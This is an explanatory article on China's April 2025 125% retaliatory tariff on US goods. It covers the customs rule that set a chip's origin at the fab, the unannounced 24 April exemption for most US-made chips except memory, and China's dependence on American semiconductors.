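# China's April 2025 tariff exemptions for US-made integrated circuits

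## The 125% tariff and the rule for which chips counted as American, 4 to 12 April 2025

On 12 April 2025 China raised its additional tariff on all goods of US origin to 125%, in retaliation for US tariffs on Chinese goods. According to importers and press reports, Chinese customs had stopped charging it on most US-made integrated circuits (chips) within two weeks. The government never published the exemption.

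The 125% tariff was charged on top of the ordinary import duty and depended on a good's country of origin, the country it legally counts as coming from. A chip's origin is not obvious, because one company may design it in California, another may build it in Taiwan and a third may finish it in Malaysia. Which chips the tariff covered therefore depended on a customs rule that most chip importers had never had much reason to think about.

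### Chipmaking stages and tariff codes

Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* divides chip manufacturing into two stages. In wafer fabrication, a factory called a fab forms transistors and other components on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. In packaging, a plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them, and prepares them to go into electronic devices. The packaging plant is often in a different country from the fab.

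Companies divide this work in different ways. A fabless company such as Qualcomm designs chips but pays a foundry, a fab that works for other firms, to make the wafers. The best-known foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. An integrated device manufacturer such as Intel or Texas Instruments designs chips and makes many of them in its own fabs, some of which are outside the United States.

Customs officers classify every good by a tariff code. The first four digits are the heading, and further digits narrow the category. Chips fall under heading 8542. Blank silicon wafers, which fabs make into chips, fall under heading 3818, among chemical products.

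### From 34% to 125% in eight days

The tariff came in three announcements. In Announcement 4, of 4 April, the Customs Tariff Commission of the State Council (2025) imposed 34% on all imports originating in the United States, to start at 12:01 on 10 April. Washington then raised its own "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods to 84%. On 9 April the commission matched that figure in Announcement 5, which USDA's *SCTC and GACC Announcements and Guidance on Additional Tariffs* (2025) gives in English. The starting time stayed the same, so no importer ever paid the 34% rate. (Some English versions have "12:01 a.m.", but the Chinese text uses the 24-hour clock, and the tariff began just after noon in Beijing.)

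The Customs Tariff Commission of the State Council then issued Announcement 6 on 11 April, raising the rate to 125% from the next day (*国务院关税税则委员会关于调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施的公告*, 2025). The commission added that US goods already had no chance of finding a market in China at such rates, and that it would ignore any further American increase.

Announcement 4 also left China's existing duty-relief policies in place but ruled out any reduction of the new tariff itself, and Announcement 6 kept those terms. The published rules therefore offered no relief from the new tariff to anyone importing US-made chips for sale in China.

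The one exception was for goods already in transit, which escaped the additional tariff if they had left their place of departure before 12:01 on 10 April and the importer declared them by the end of 13 May. In *《海关总署关于对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施有关执行事项的公告》的解读* (2025), its explanation of the rule, the General Administration of Customs told importers to enter the date on which the goods left the first foreign port and to mark the declaration as goods in transit. Importers who had already paid the tariff on these goods could claim it back with interest.

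Bonded goods, which importers bring into a special zone or a factory working for export without paying duty at the border, also kept their usual treatment. The additional tariff was due only if the goods, or products made from them, were sold inside China. Customs barred bonded warehouses from simple processing that would change the tariff code or origin of American goods, which closed one way of avoiding the tariff.

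### The CSIA's "urgent notice"

On 11 April the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), a state-backed trade body, sent its members an "urgent notice" on how to determine a chip's country of origin. SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) includes an English version. The CSIA wrote that customs rules base a chip's origin on a change in its four-digit tariff code, and that the origin is therefore the place where the wafer was fabricated. It recommended that importers declare the fab's location as the origin, whether or not the chip had been packaged.

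In the Chinese text, which the semiconductor news site ijiwei (2025) reproduced, the CSIA also asked companies to have "PO" documents ready in case customs checked. The CSIA did not define "PO", which in trade usually stands for purchase order.

Several outlets took the notice for a change in the law. Chen, in *Chip war*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, appeared under a headline about China amending its place-of-origin rule. But the CSIA is not a customs authority and cannot amend anything. An unnamed source at the association told a Chinese financial daily that the notice was not new policy, and that it was meant to give the industry a common understanding of rules the government had already made. SMM's *The "Place of Tape-Out as Origin" Rule for Semiconductors Clarified Again!* (2025) relays that account, along with the view of Shengxin Yang, an analyst at the research firm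 Sigmaintell, that China's customs standards for chips had not changed. ("Tape-out" is the usual translation of the notice's Chinese term. Strictly it refers to a trial run of a new design, but here it stands for fabrication.)

According to Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market*, some analysts suggested that Beijing could have determined a chip's origin by where value is added along the supply chain or where the profits end up. Either test would probably have counted many more chips from American companies as American. Geopolitechs attributes the decision to keep the old standard to China's need to keep its electronics exports competitive, which is plausible, though no official gave that reason.

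### Why a change of heading points to the fab

The legal argument starts from the State Council's 2004 Regulations on the Origin of Import and Export Goods (*中华人民共和国进出口货物原产地条例*). Under Article 3, a good made in several countries originates in the country where it was last substantially transformed, meaning changed enough to become a new product. Article 6, which the CSIA quoted in its notice, makes a change in tariff classification the basic test, with value added and particular manufacturing steps as supplementary tests.

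Customs Order 122, the other text that the CSIA cited, supplies the detail. In the amended version, the General Administration of Customs' *Provisions on the Standards for Substantial Changes* (2024), Article 4 requires the change to occur at the level of the four-digit heading. Article 6 sets the value test:

(ex-works price − value of non-originating materials) ÷ ex-works price ≥ 30%

Article 7, however, keeps the value and manufacturing-step tests for goods on an annexed list. That list, the General Administration of Customs' *适用制造或者加工工序及从价百分比标准的货物清单* (2018), has no entry for heading 8542. A chip's origin therefore depends only on the change of tariff heading, however much value a packaging plant adds.

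A blank wafer falls under heading 3818. The international explanatory notes to that heading exclude extensively worked wafers, such as those that have undergone selective diffusion, which adds impurities to chosen areas of the silicon to form circuit elements. A wafer with finished circuits belongs in 8542 even before it is cut into chips. FedEx's checklist for shippers makes the same distinction, listing unetched wafers under 3818 and etched wafers for integrated circuits under 8542. Britain's customs authority, HMRC, has had a separate code within 8542 for uncut wafers with finished circuits, which it describes in *Monolithic digital integrated circuits (mos technology) wafers not yet cut into chips*.

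The fab turns a good of heading 3818 into a good of heading 8542. Packaging doesn't change the heading, so the last change happens in the fab, and the fab's location is the chip's origin.

The neighbouring tariff heading, 8541, has the opposite rule. It covers diodes, transistors and light-emitting diodes, which are on the annexed list and count as originating in the country that solders and packages them, provided the value test is also met. A transistor fabricated in Texas and packaged in Malaysia could therefore count as Malaysian in China, while a chip fabricated and packaged in the same places would count as American.

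### Two chips and a landed cost

If a US company designs a phone processor in California, TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan and a contractor packages it in Malaysia, the chip counts as Taiwanese and owes no additional tariff. The design does not affect origin, because a design file is not a material with a tariff heading to change. The wafer's heading changes from 3818 to 8542 in Taiwan and does not change again in Malaysia. EETop, a Chinese information platform for chipmakers, reached the same conclusion about Qualcomm and AMD, according to a Reuters report of 11 April that Nenni reposted on an industry forum (*China*).

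A chip fabricated in Texas and packaged in Malaysia counts as American and is subject to the 125% tariff. If the chip is packaged in China instead, its origin is still American, but the wafer is imported rather than the packaged chip. Under the customs authority's explanation, a bonded plant that sells its finished products inside China declares and pays duty on the materials it brought in. The tariff would then apply to the value of the wafer, which is lower than that of the packaged chip.

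For a packaged chip with a customs value of $100, the sum needs three other rates:

- **Ordinary duty:** zero. The CSIA source said that China had kept to zero tariffs on integrated circuits.
- **Value-added tax (VAT):** 13%, China's standard rate. USDA shows that customs charges VAT on the value including tariffs, so the tariff also raises the tax.
- **Older additional tariffs:** none. China still had retaliatory tariffs on its books from the earlier trade war. Its list of US goods subject to an extra 5%, *对美实施加征 5%关税商品清单*, contains no code under 8542, and the example assumes that the other lists of that period did not cover the chip either.

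| | No additional tariff | 84% (from 10 April) | 125% (from 12 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs value | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Ordinary duty | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Additional tariff | $0.00 | $84.00 | $125.00 |
| VAT at 13% | $13.00 | $23.92 | $29.25 |
| Landed cost | $113.00 | $207.92 | $254.25 |

The 125% tariff multiplies the landed cost by 2.25. A manufacturer that can set import VAT against the VAT on its own sales would recover the import VAT, but not the tariff, which is $125 on $100 of chips.

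### How US customs treats the same question

American customs officials also look at where a chip was fabricated, but they decide its origin case by case, by asking whether a process gives an article a new name, character or use.

In September 2024 3PEAK, a chip company that designs its products in China, obtained a ruling on whether its analog chips (chips that handle continuous signals such as voltage) were subject to the additional US duty of 25% on certain Chinese goods. Foundries in Japan or Taiwan fabricated the chips, and contractors in China packaged them. In *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024), U.S. Customs and Border Protection held that the chips came from Japan or Taiwan, depending on the foundry, because each of the 12,000 chips on a Japanese wafer, or the 36,000 on a Taiwanese one, already worked as a complete circuit when it left the fab. The agency considered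 cutting the wafer and packaging the pieces minor by comparison. It cited two other rulings from 2024, which treated silicon carbide diodes that a company fabricated in the United States and finished in China as American.

In a 1980 ruling, the agency had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that assembly did transform silicon chips because they had no functional use until a plant had attached the lead wires and encapsulated them. The agency says the two rulings are consistent because it has always looked for the operations that make the circuit functional. Under that test, packaging could still decide a chip's origin if essential connections were made only at that stage. China's test does not allow this once the wafer is classified under heading 8542. For diodes, the United States based origin on fabrication, whereas the Chinese list bases it on packaging.

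China's definition was close to the one US customs was already applying to Chinese companies, and the two agreed for ordinary chips. This made it hard to attack China's position as improvised.

### Which companies the rule caught

Ijiwei counted the main manufacturers' US fabs, and TrendForce's *China's New Chip-Origin Rules Put Foundries and IDMs on Edge* (2025) reported the figures.

| Company | Type | US fabs | Share of wafer output from the US |
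|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | Integrated device manufacturer | 5 | Most of its in-house output |
| Infineon | Integrated device manufacturer | 5 | 20–30% |
| Intel | Integrated device manufacturer | 4 | 20–30% |
| NXP | Integrated device manufacturer | 4 | 30–40% |
| Analog Devices | Integrated device manufacturer | 3 | 30–40% |
| Micron | Integrated device manufacturer | 3 | Not given |
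| Samsung | Integrated device manufacturer | 2 | Not given |
| GlobalFoundries | Foundry | 3 | Not given |
| TSMC | Foundry | 2 | Not given |
| Tower Semiconductor | Foundry | 2 | Not given |
| X-Fab | Foundry | 1 | Not given |

The count is rough. TrendForce gives a total of 35, but the entries add up to 34 and include an Intel fab still under construction in Ohio and a Samsung fab in Texas not due to open until 2027. The list also omits onsemi, a US manufacturer that EETop named among the exposed companies.

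The table shows that a company's nationality mattered little. Infineon is German, NXP Dutch and Samsung South Korean, but chips from their American fabs counted as American, while chips from Taiwan sold by AMD, a US company, did not. TSMC had begun mass production in Arizona in late 2024, so a fabless company that moved orders there would have made those chips subject to the tariff.

The share of a company's output made in the United States, and how easily it could supply China from elsewhere, are better guides to how badly it stood to suffer than its number of fabs. In *The implementation of China's new chip import regulations* (Zhou, Wu and Gu, 2025), a report for the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*, industry insiders said that Texas Instruments and Analog Devices would suffer most, and Nvidia and AMD little. Intel was somewhere in between. It took 29% of its 2024 revenue from mainland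 China and Hong Kong, but had large fabs in Ireland and Israel that could eventually supply Chinese customers. Texas Instruments was less able to shift its supply. In the financial daily's report relayed by SMM, the head of a Chinese analog chip company said that high-end analog designs depend closely on the manufacturing process, so production is hard to move quickly.

### A standstill at the border

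Before April 2025, declaring the wrong origin had cost importers little, because chips were generally duty-free wherever they came from. Industry insiders in the same report said companies had declared the place of design, fabrication or packaging as the origin, more or less as they chose. A distributor in TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025) said importers had often relied on the product label. Since most packaging plants were in Southeast Asia, the trade had at first expected the tariff to do little harm.

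Those habits also affect the trade figures, because the State Council's origin rules apply to customs statistics. According to customs data cited by Zhou and colleagues, China imported semiconductor products worth 3,273.87 billion yuan in 2024, including manufacturing equipment, and only 3.76% of that came directly from the United States. The American share would exclude any Texas-made chip that an importer had declared as Malaysian.

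Importers now had to prove a chip's origin and departure date, which nobody had recorded. Many packages carry marks for both the fab and the packaging plant, an executive at a large chip distributor told Zhou and colleagues, but customers had never cared about them. It was harder to prove that a given American chip had left before the 10 April deadline, because distributors usually shipped chips to Hong Kong in bulk and left customers to collect them and clear customs themselves. Customs brokers did not know which papers would secure the in-transit exemption, and a person at one brokerage said that some local customs offices did not know either.

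Trade in the affected chips largely stopped. The executive's customers suspended collection of chips fabricated in the United States, and the distributors told TMTPost that many US chip companies had stopped quoting prices for new Chinese orders. Trivium China expected imports of US-origin chips to end almost overnight, causing havoc for Chinese manufacturers that relied on them. One Intel distributor said that buyers of Intel processors had considered stockpiling but decided against it. Most of them expected the dispute to change course and did not want to be left with chips they had bought in a panic.

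## The unannounced exemption of 24 April 2025 and how it became known

The first sign of a change came on Thursday 24 April, when import agencies in Shenzhen, the electronics hub next to Hong Kong, found that customs was no longer charging the additional tariff on most American chips. The next day, Liu and Gan reported details from three of these agencies in the CNN article *China quietly rolls back retaliatory tariffs on some US-made semiconductors*.

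Chen Shaoling, a manager at the import agency Zhengnenliang Supply Chain, discovered during a routine customs clearance that the tariff on eight kinds of integrated circuit, covering most semiconductors except memory chips, had gone to zero. "We only found out after we filed the declaration," she told CNN. On the same day, another agency, Shenzhen HJET Supply Chain, posted on social media that a new customs notice had exempted eight tariff codes from the additional tariff on US goods. An employee who answered CNN's call confirmed this and said local customs had told the company on Thursday. Taihang Semiconductor, a Shenzhen chip importer, said it had also received a notice but would not give details.

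Some companies may have heard slightly earlier. Awesome Capital's *China exempts some goods from US tariffs* (2025), a blog's copy of a Reuters report from 25 April, cites an unnamed source at a company that designs memory chips, who said the CSIA had told the company "earlier this week" about waivers on eight types of chip. When Reuters asked the CSIA, it replied that this was a matter for customs. In the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, Yang and Chen's *China reportedly considers exempting some US goods from 125% retaliatory tariffs* relays Chinese media reports that several traders had received the news verbally.

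These accounts differ on who passed on the news and how. None of the outlets printed the customs notice, so its wording and legal basis are unknown. The published rules still allowed no reduction of the new tariff, so if a customs officer had refused the zero rate, the importer would have had no public document to cite.

### The Caijing report and the official response

The Chinese business magazine Caijing (not Caixin) reported the exemption on the morning of Friday 25 April. Chen's *China said to waive retaliatory tariffs on some US chip imports*, in the *South China Morning Post*, summarised the report. Customs had exempted at least eight codes for integrated circuits, but memory chips were still subject to the tariff. Importers could reclaim duties they had already paid. Caijing's sources were several technology companies that import chips, including one in Shanghai, so the evidence did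 not come only from Shenzhen.

Liu and Gan report that the article was removed roughly three hours after publication, and Chen found it gone from both Caijing's website and its WeChat channel by noon. None of them says who took it down or why. The removal is weak evidence that the article was wrong, since the Shenzhen agencies gave CNN a matching account from their own dealings with customs.

Chinese authorities neither confirmed nor denied the exemption. The General Administration of Customs and the customs offices in Shenzhen and Zhongshan told CNN that they were not aware of it, although HJET said its information came from Shenzhen customs. A foreign ministry spokesperson said he was not familiar with the situation. His answer is weak evidence because the foreign ministry does not run the tariff and referred Reuters to the "relevant authorities". Those authorities, the customs agency and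 the commerce ministry, did not reply to Reuters.

With no official text to cite, reports that day differed on whether the exemption had taken effect. An early Reuters story, carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, said that China was "considering" exemptions and that, according to Caijing, Beijing was preparing to include eight chip-related items. A later version said China had exempted some goods, citing businesses that had been notified. Trivium China's *China quietly de-escalating in tariff standoff* (2025) read Caijing as saying that the exemption was in force from 24 April, which fits what the import agencies saw. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, also gives 24 April as the start date, but it relies on news reports and so adds no independent evidence.

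Investors seem to have believed the news. Shares in China's two largest foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong, fell 2.8% and 6.28% in Hong Kong that Friday, while the Hang Seng Tech Index rose slightly.

### Which chips were exempt

The Chinese technology site Mydrivers gives the most detailed breakdown, using six-digit codes within heading 8542. TrendForce's *China Rumored to Ease 125% Tariffs on Semiconductors, Excluding Storage Chips* relays it.

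| Code | Type of chip | Reported treatment from 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| 854231 | Processors and controllers | Exempt |
| 854232 | Memory | Still subject to 125% |
| 854233 | Amplifiers | Exempt |
| 854239 | Other integrated circuits | Exempt |

The table lists three exempt categories, but the importers spoke of eight codes, probably because China divides the international six-digit categories into narrower ones of its own. Heading 8542 has only five six-digit categories, one of them for parts, so the eight exempt codes must be longer national ones. Reuters's phrase "eight types of microchips" is therefore misleading. None of CNN, Reuters or TrendForce lists all eight codes, so it is impossible to check whether every chip in the three categories was exempt.

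Digitimes attributes a larger number to Caijing. Yang and Chen write that a document circulating in Chinese media listed more than ten codes, including lithography machines, etching equipment and testing instruments as well as chips. The two figures are compatible if the eight codes were for chips and the rest were for equipment. Washington Examiner's *China exempts some US-made goods from steep tariff* offers some support for an equipment exemption, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report that chipmaking equipment was among the exempt goods.

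The reports also conflict on which kinds of chip were exempt. Liu and Gan wrote that the exemption appeared to apply only to logic chips, which process data. But Mydrivers reported that amplifiers, which are analog chips, were exempt. The Reuters source also said that analog chips were exempt and memory chips were not. CNN's own source, Chen Shaoling, described the exemption as covering most semiconductors except memory. "Logic chips" was therefore too narrow a description, and "everything except memory" is closer to what importers described.

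The difference was large for companies such as Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, which sell mainly analog chips and which industry insiders had expected the tariff to hurt most. If the exemption had covered only logic chips, much of what these companies made in the United States would still have been subject to the 125% tariff.

The full tariff still applied to memory chips. Reuters said this would probably affect Micron, the largest American memory producer, though only chips from Micron's US fabs would have counted as American.

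TrendForce also named Qualcomm, along with Intel and Texas Instruments, as a company whose chips might soon be exempted. But Qualcomm chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan counted as Taiwanese and did not need an exemption. Two weeks earlier, InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs* had made the same point about American companies that outsource their manufacturing. CNN made a related mistake when it wrote that earlier in April China had "removed" tariffs on such chips, which the tariff had never covered.

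### Refunds for 10 to 24 April

Chen, citing Caijing, reports that customs told companies on 24 April that they could reclaim duties paid on the exempt chips from 10 to 24 April. Trivium China gives the same dates, also citing Caijing.

Two tariff rates applied during that period, so the refund would depend on when the importer declared the goods. The table continues the example of a packaged chip with a customs value of $100, which would cost $113 to import without the additional tariff. The extra VAT is the 13% that customs charged on the tariff.

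| | Declared 10–11 April (84%) | Declared 12–24 April (125%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landed cost as paid | $207.92 | $254.25 |
| Additional tariff | $84.00 | $125.00 |
| Extra VAT | $10.92 | $16.25 |
| Cost after refund of tariff only | $123.92 | $129.25 |
| Cost after refund of tariff and extra VAT | $113.00 | $113.00 |

Chen's summary mentions only duties, leaving open whether customs would also refund the extra VAT. If not, an importer that could not recover the tax through its own sales would still lose $10.92 or $16.25.

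If customs paid the refunds as Caijing described, the exemption was in effect retroactive to the first day of the tariff. An importer of American processors would only have lost the use of its money for up to two weeks. None of these reports gives a total for the refunds or names a company that had received one. The sums may have been small, since many buyers had stopped collecting American chips during those two weeks.

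### Exemptions for other goods

The chip exemptions were part of a wider set. In the second week of April, Chinese officials had begun asking foreign companies which US imports they could not easily replace, according to Bloomberg's *China's stealth exemptions may amount to a quarter of US imports*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. The requests therefore began at about the time the 125% rate took effect.

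By 25 April a commerce ministry taskforce was collecting lists of products that might qualify and inviting companies to submit their own, a person with knowledge of the effort told Reuters (*China exempts some goods from US tariffs to limit trade war pain*, Air Freight News). The ministry said it had met more than 80 foreign companies and business chambers to discuss the effect of US tariffs, but did not mention exemptions. Michael Hart, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, said the government had been asking members which American goods they could not find elsewhere and needed to keep their supply chains running.

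The best evidence for any exemption outside the chip industry came from the French aircraft engine maker Safran. Its chief executive, Olivier Andries, said on a 25 April earnings call that China had decided the night before to exempt engines, nacelles (the housings around engines), landing gear and parts. Andries was speaking on the record to investors about Safran's own business, whereas most of the chip evidence came from agencies describing what customs had told them.

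On the same Friday, a list of 131 product categories was circulating on Chinese social media and among trade groups. It ranged from vaccines and chemicals to jet engines and, according to the later version of the Reuters report, included eight types of chip. Reuters could not verify the list. The brokerage Huatai Securities calculated that the categories covered $45 billion of China's imports in the previous year. Bloomberg put the figure at about $40 billion, or 24% of Chinese imports from the United States in 2024. Neither figure is evidence that the list was genuine.

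Chips were probably a minority of that trade. China imported $11.7 billion of semiconductors from the United States in 2024, according to customs data that Liu and Gan cite. Even if the list had covered all of them, they would have made up only 25% to 30% of the list's value, and memory chips were not exempt.

Bloomberg's later reporting gave the list some support. People familiar with the matter said that at least half a dozen companies had imported goods on the list without paying the tariff. They also said that officials would keep adjusting the exemptions and might remove products if China found substitutes. Bloomberg still could not establish where the list had come from.

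Over the following days officials continued to contact companies privately. On Sunday 27 April the government of Xiamen, an electronics centre in Fujian province, sent textile and semiconductor companies a survey on how the tariffs were affecting them. On Monday the government of Shanghai's Pudong district contacted a drug company about a list of exempt products. On Tuesday Reuters reported that China had waived the tariff on ethane, which Chinese processors use to make plastics and could buy only from the United States.

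On 30 April, Reuters reported that a private "whitelist" existed, citing two unnamed people. The Star carried the report as *China creates list of US-made goods exempt from 125% tariffs*. One source, who worked at the drug company that Pudong officials had contacted, said authorities were telling companies individually that a list of exempt product classifications existed. The second source said some companies had to approach the authorities to ask whether their products were on it. Neither knew how many products it covered. The whitelist may have been the same document as the list of 131 categories, but Reuters did not establish a connection.

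### Could the in-transit rule explain some duty-free entries?

Goods shipped before the tariff began were already exempt under the published in-transit rule, so an American product that entered China without the tariff in late April had not necessarily benefited from a secret exemption.

This complicates the evidence from the American Chamber of Commerce. Hart said on 25 April that some members had imported goods in the past week without paying the new tariffs. *China Lifts 125% Tariffs on U.S. Semiconductors... Considering Exemptions for Medical Equipment*, in The Asia Business Daily, quotes him as saying that reports of duty-free drug imports had come in the week before. A container that left California in early April could easily have arrived in that period and qualified as goods in transit.

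One reason to doubt this explanation for the drugs is that Hart believed the exemptions applied to particular drugs, while the in-transit rule covered all goods. Another is that a company that had used the rule should have known, because Announcement 58 of the General Administration of Customs required importers to check the departure date themselves and apply. But the reports reached the public through Hart, who may not have known what each member had entered on its declaration, so the in-transit rule could still explain some of these entries.

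A rule based on departure dates does not explain what happened to chips. It would have treated memory chips and processors alike, but the importers described a change by tariff code that did not cover memory. It also would not have led customs to send out a notice about eight codes.

### How well supported each claim is

No Chinese authority confirmed any of these exemptions between 24 and 30 April. The strongest evidence is therefore matching accounts from people who dealt with customs themselves, or a statement by a named executive about their own company. Many of the other press reports repeat Caijing or one another, so they don't provide separate confirmation.

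| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Customs stopped charging the additional tariff on most US-made chips by 24 April | Shenzhen import agencies, Caijing's importers and a Reuters source | Well confirmed |
| The exemption covered eight codes and left out memory | The same sources, though Caijing said "at least" eight | Well confirmed |
| Aircraft engines and parts were exempt | Safran's chief executive, on the record | One source, but a strong one |
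| Processors, amplifiers and other circuits were the exempt categories | Mydrivers, with partial support from the Reuters source on analog chips | Mostly singly sourced |
| Importers could reclaim duties paid from 10 to 24 April | Caijing, relayed by Chen and Trivium China | Singly sourced |
| A private whitelist existed | Two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters | One news agency |
| The list of 131 categories was an official document | Unknown origin, though companies imported some listed goods duty-free | Unverified |

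## What the exemption showed about China's dependence on US chips

Commentators in April 2025 generally thought Beijing had exempted the goods it could neither make at home nor buy elsewhere. Liu and Gan presented the exemptions this way on CNN, quoting Duncan Clark, chairman of the investment advisory firm BDA, who said China did not have "autonomy in chips" and that "it's going to be a while before it can be fully autonomous." Ray Wang, a Washington analyst of US-China technology competition, expected American companies such as Intel, Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries to benefit.

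Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese officials had been asking foreign companies which US imports they could not easily replace, which is one piece of direct evidence for this reading. But China may still be able to make a hard-to-replace good or buy it elsewhere, and for many chips there is a large difference between being hard to replace and being unavailable outside the US.

The episode was also too short to show whether Chinese manufacturers could do without American chips. Customs charged the tariff on most chips for only two weeks. An Intel distributor told Zhou and colleagues that most of its customers had just finished ordering for the second quarter, so it expected little effect on demand or prices until the summer.

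### About 3% of chip imports

China imported $385 billion of chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, according to customs data reported by Jiang in *China’s 2024 chip imports surged 10.4% to US$385 billion*. Trading Economics' *China Imports from United States of Electrical, electronic equipment*, which republishes United Nations trade data, puts imports from the United States at $11.75 billion under heading 8542, or about 3% of the total. Both figures cover only integrated circuits. Trading Economics lists another $1.04 billion of US diodes, transistors and similar devices separately.

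The US share of China's chip imports is so small that disruption to that trade barely affects the total. China imported $229.1 billion of chips from January to July 2025, up 8.0% from the same months of 2024, according to the General Administration of Customs, even though that period included the tariff.

A share by value is a poor guide to need, however. A carmaker that is missing a one-dollar power chip can't finish the car.

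The 3% figure is also probably too low, even as a measure of chips fabricated in the United States, because importers had often declared the place of packaging as the origin. It also leaves out chips inside finished devices. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that most chips entering the United States arrive inside phones, computers and other products, which trade data record as devices. China's figures have the same gap, though probably a smaller one, because so many of the world's electronics are assembled there.

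The largest omission is chips that American companies design and have made abroad, such as Qualcomm's. The 3% therefore measures reliance on American fabs and says almost nothing about reliance on American companies. Intel alone took $15.5 billion of revenue from mainland China and Hong Kong in 2024, according to Zhou and colleagues, which is more than all the chips that Chinese customs recorded as American that year. (Revenue and import values are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.)

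Nvidia's AI chips are the clearest example of US chips that hardly depended on the exemption, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. China's access to them depends on US export controls and Beijing's own purchasing policy. That access matters much more to Chinese computing than the tariff did, but it can't be judged from the exemption. According to market sources cited in Jay Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026), large Chinese AI companies were buying more domestic AI chips by July 2026 under direct pressure from Beijing.

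### Processors, analog chips and memory

GTAIC's *China’s Imports from U.S* (2025), a commercial compilation of United Nations trade data, breaks down US exports to China by six-digit product code. It seems to use US export records, because it includes US export categories such as "low value export shipments". If so, it would exclude wafers that went to Southeast Asia for packaging, and it may include foreign chips re-exported from the United States.

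| Type of chip | US shipments to China, 2024 | Main producers with US fabs | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and controllers | $5.76 billion | Intel | AMD chips made in Taiwan, Intel chips made in Ireland or Israel |
| Other integrated circuits, probably including many analog chips | $2.50 billion | Texas Instruments, Analog Devices | Renesas, Silergy, Chinese analog companies |
| Amplifiers | $0.37 billion | Texas Instruments, Analog Devices | As above |
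| Memory | Below about $0.16 billion | Micron | Samsung, SK Hynix, CXMT |

GTAIC gives no figure for memory. Memory was not among the 130 largest goods, the smallest of which was worth $160 million, so its value was at most that amount.

Intel has a large share of the Chinese market for server and personal computer chips, and its customers include Lenovo and Inspur. A person at a large electronics trading group told Zhou and colleagues that the tariff would significantly affect the Xeon server processors Intel was selling in China.

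China could have turned to AMD for an alternative to Intel's US-made processors. AMD's processors run the same software and are made mainly in Taiwan. But computer makers would have had to design and test new circuit boards for them, and AMD would have needed enough capacity at TSMC to supply Intel's customers. China would also still have relied on an American company.

Chinese foundries were a weaker alternative. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, found that they ran profitably and at full capacity in the first half of 2026 at mature nodes, the older manufacturing processes. They still trailed in leading-edge processes and in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on a wafer, and advanced processors need both.

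The value of the processor trade also varies widely. In GTAIC's series, it fell from $9.72 billion in 2021 to $2.51 billion in 2023, then more than doubled in 2024, so a single year's value is an unreliable measure of China's need.

China had more suppliers of its own for analog chips, but still depended heavily on foreign companies. Analog chips are cheap, change slowly and mostly use mature processes, which suits Chinese fabs. According to Zhiyan Consulting figures cited by Zhou and colleagues, Chinese companies supplied 16% of the country's analog chips in 2024, up from 9% in 2019. Their share was only about 10% in car electronics, and the market for high-end products relied almost completely on foreign companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip industry's lobby group, notes that China's 2015 industrial plan aimed for 70% self-sufficiency across all semiconductors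 by 2025.

Some of this dependence was due to price. An industry expert told Zhou and colleagues that Chinese manufacturers had gone back to Texas Instruments because it and other companies had started a price war at the low end of the market. Those buyers had alternatives, so a 125% tariff would have pushed many of them back to Chinese suppliers, raising their costs but hardly causing a crisis.

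For other buyers, switching would have been slow. A chip designer moving production to another fab has to adapt the design and pay for new trial production, a cost noted in TrendForce's *China's New Chip Origin Rules Could Benefit Qualcomm, AMD* (2025). Electronics manufacturers in a hurry might instead buy from a second source, a company whose chip does nearly the same job. TrendForce's example is Silergy, whose products closely resemble those of Texas Instruments. Bernstein analysts quoted by InnovationAus said Renesas of Japan could also benefit. If no close match exists, the manufacturer has to redesign the circuit board and retest the product, which often takes more than a year for a car part.

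American companies could not quickly move production to China either. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed American chip suppliers and found that chips made at Chinese foundries accounted for less than 2% of their chip sales.

Trade after the exemption suggests that Chinese buyers still wanted American analog chips. Imports of these chips reached a record in July 2025, up 324.9% on a year earlier, though they remained a small part of the overall trade, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2025). Some of that rise may reflect changes in the origin importers declared. If they had declared a Texas-made chip as Malaysian in 2024 and as American after the CSIA's notice, recorded imports from the United States would have risen without any extra chips arriving. Companies may also have been stockpiling in case the tariff returned.

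More than a year later the gap was still wide. 中财网's *AI驱动模拟芯片周期上行 国产龙头迎放量机遇* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of brokerage research, says that Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Monolithic Power Systems had combined revenue of about $8.2 billion from China in 2025. SG Micro, a leading Chinese analog company, had revenue of 3.9 billion yuan, or less than $0.6 billion. The comparison leaves out SG Micro's Chinese rivals. Also, not all of the $8.2 billion depended on American fabs, because Monolithic Power Systems outsources its chip production.

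In July 2026, Texas Instruments reported unexpectedly strong demand from carmakers and its first analog price increases in years (Joseph Chen, *Texas Instruments sees China EV surge and rising analog prices*, 2026). The price increases may suggest that its customers could not easily switch suppliers, but analog chips were also in short supply, with delivery times of up to six months for some products.

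Importers' accounts indicate that China kept the tariff on US-made memory chips, which is consistent with Beijing exempting only what it could not replace. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea lead the memory market, and Chinese companies such as CXMT were also producing. Memory chips follow common industry standards, so a manufacturer can usually change supplier without redesigning its product, though it still has to test the new part. Memory was also China's largest category of chip exports in July 2025, at $8.53 billion for the month, although some of this came from Korean-owned fabs in China.

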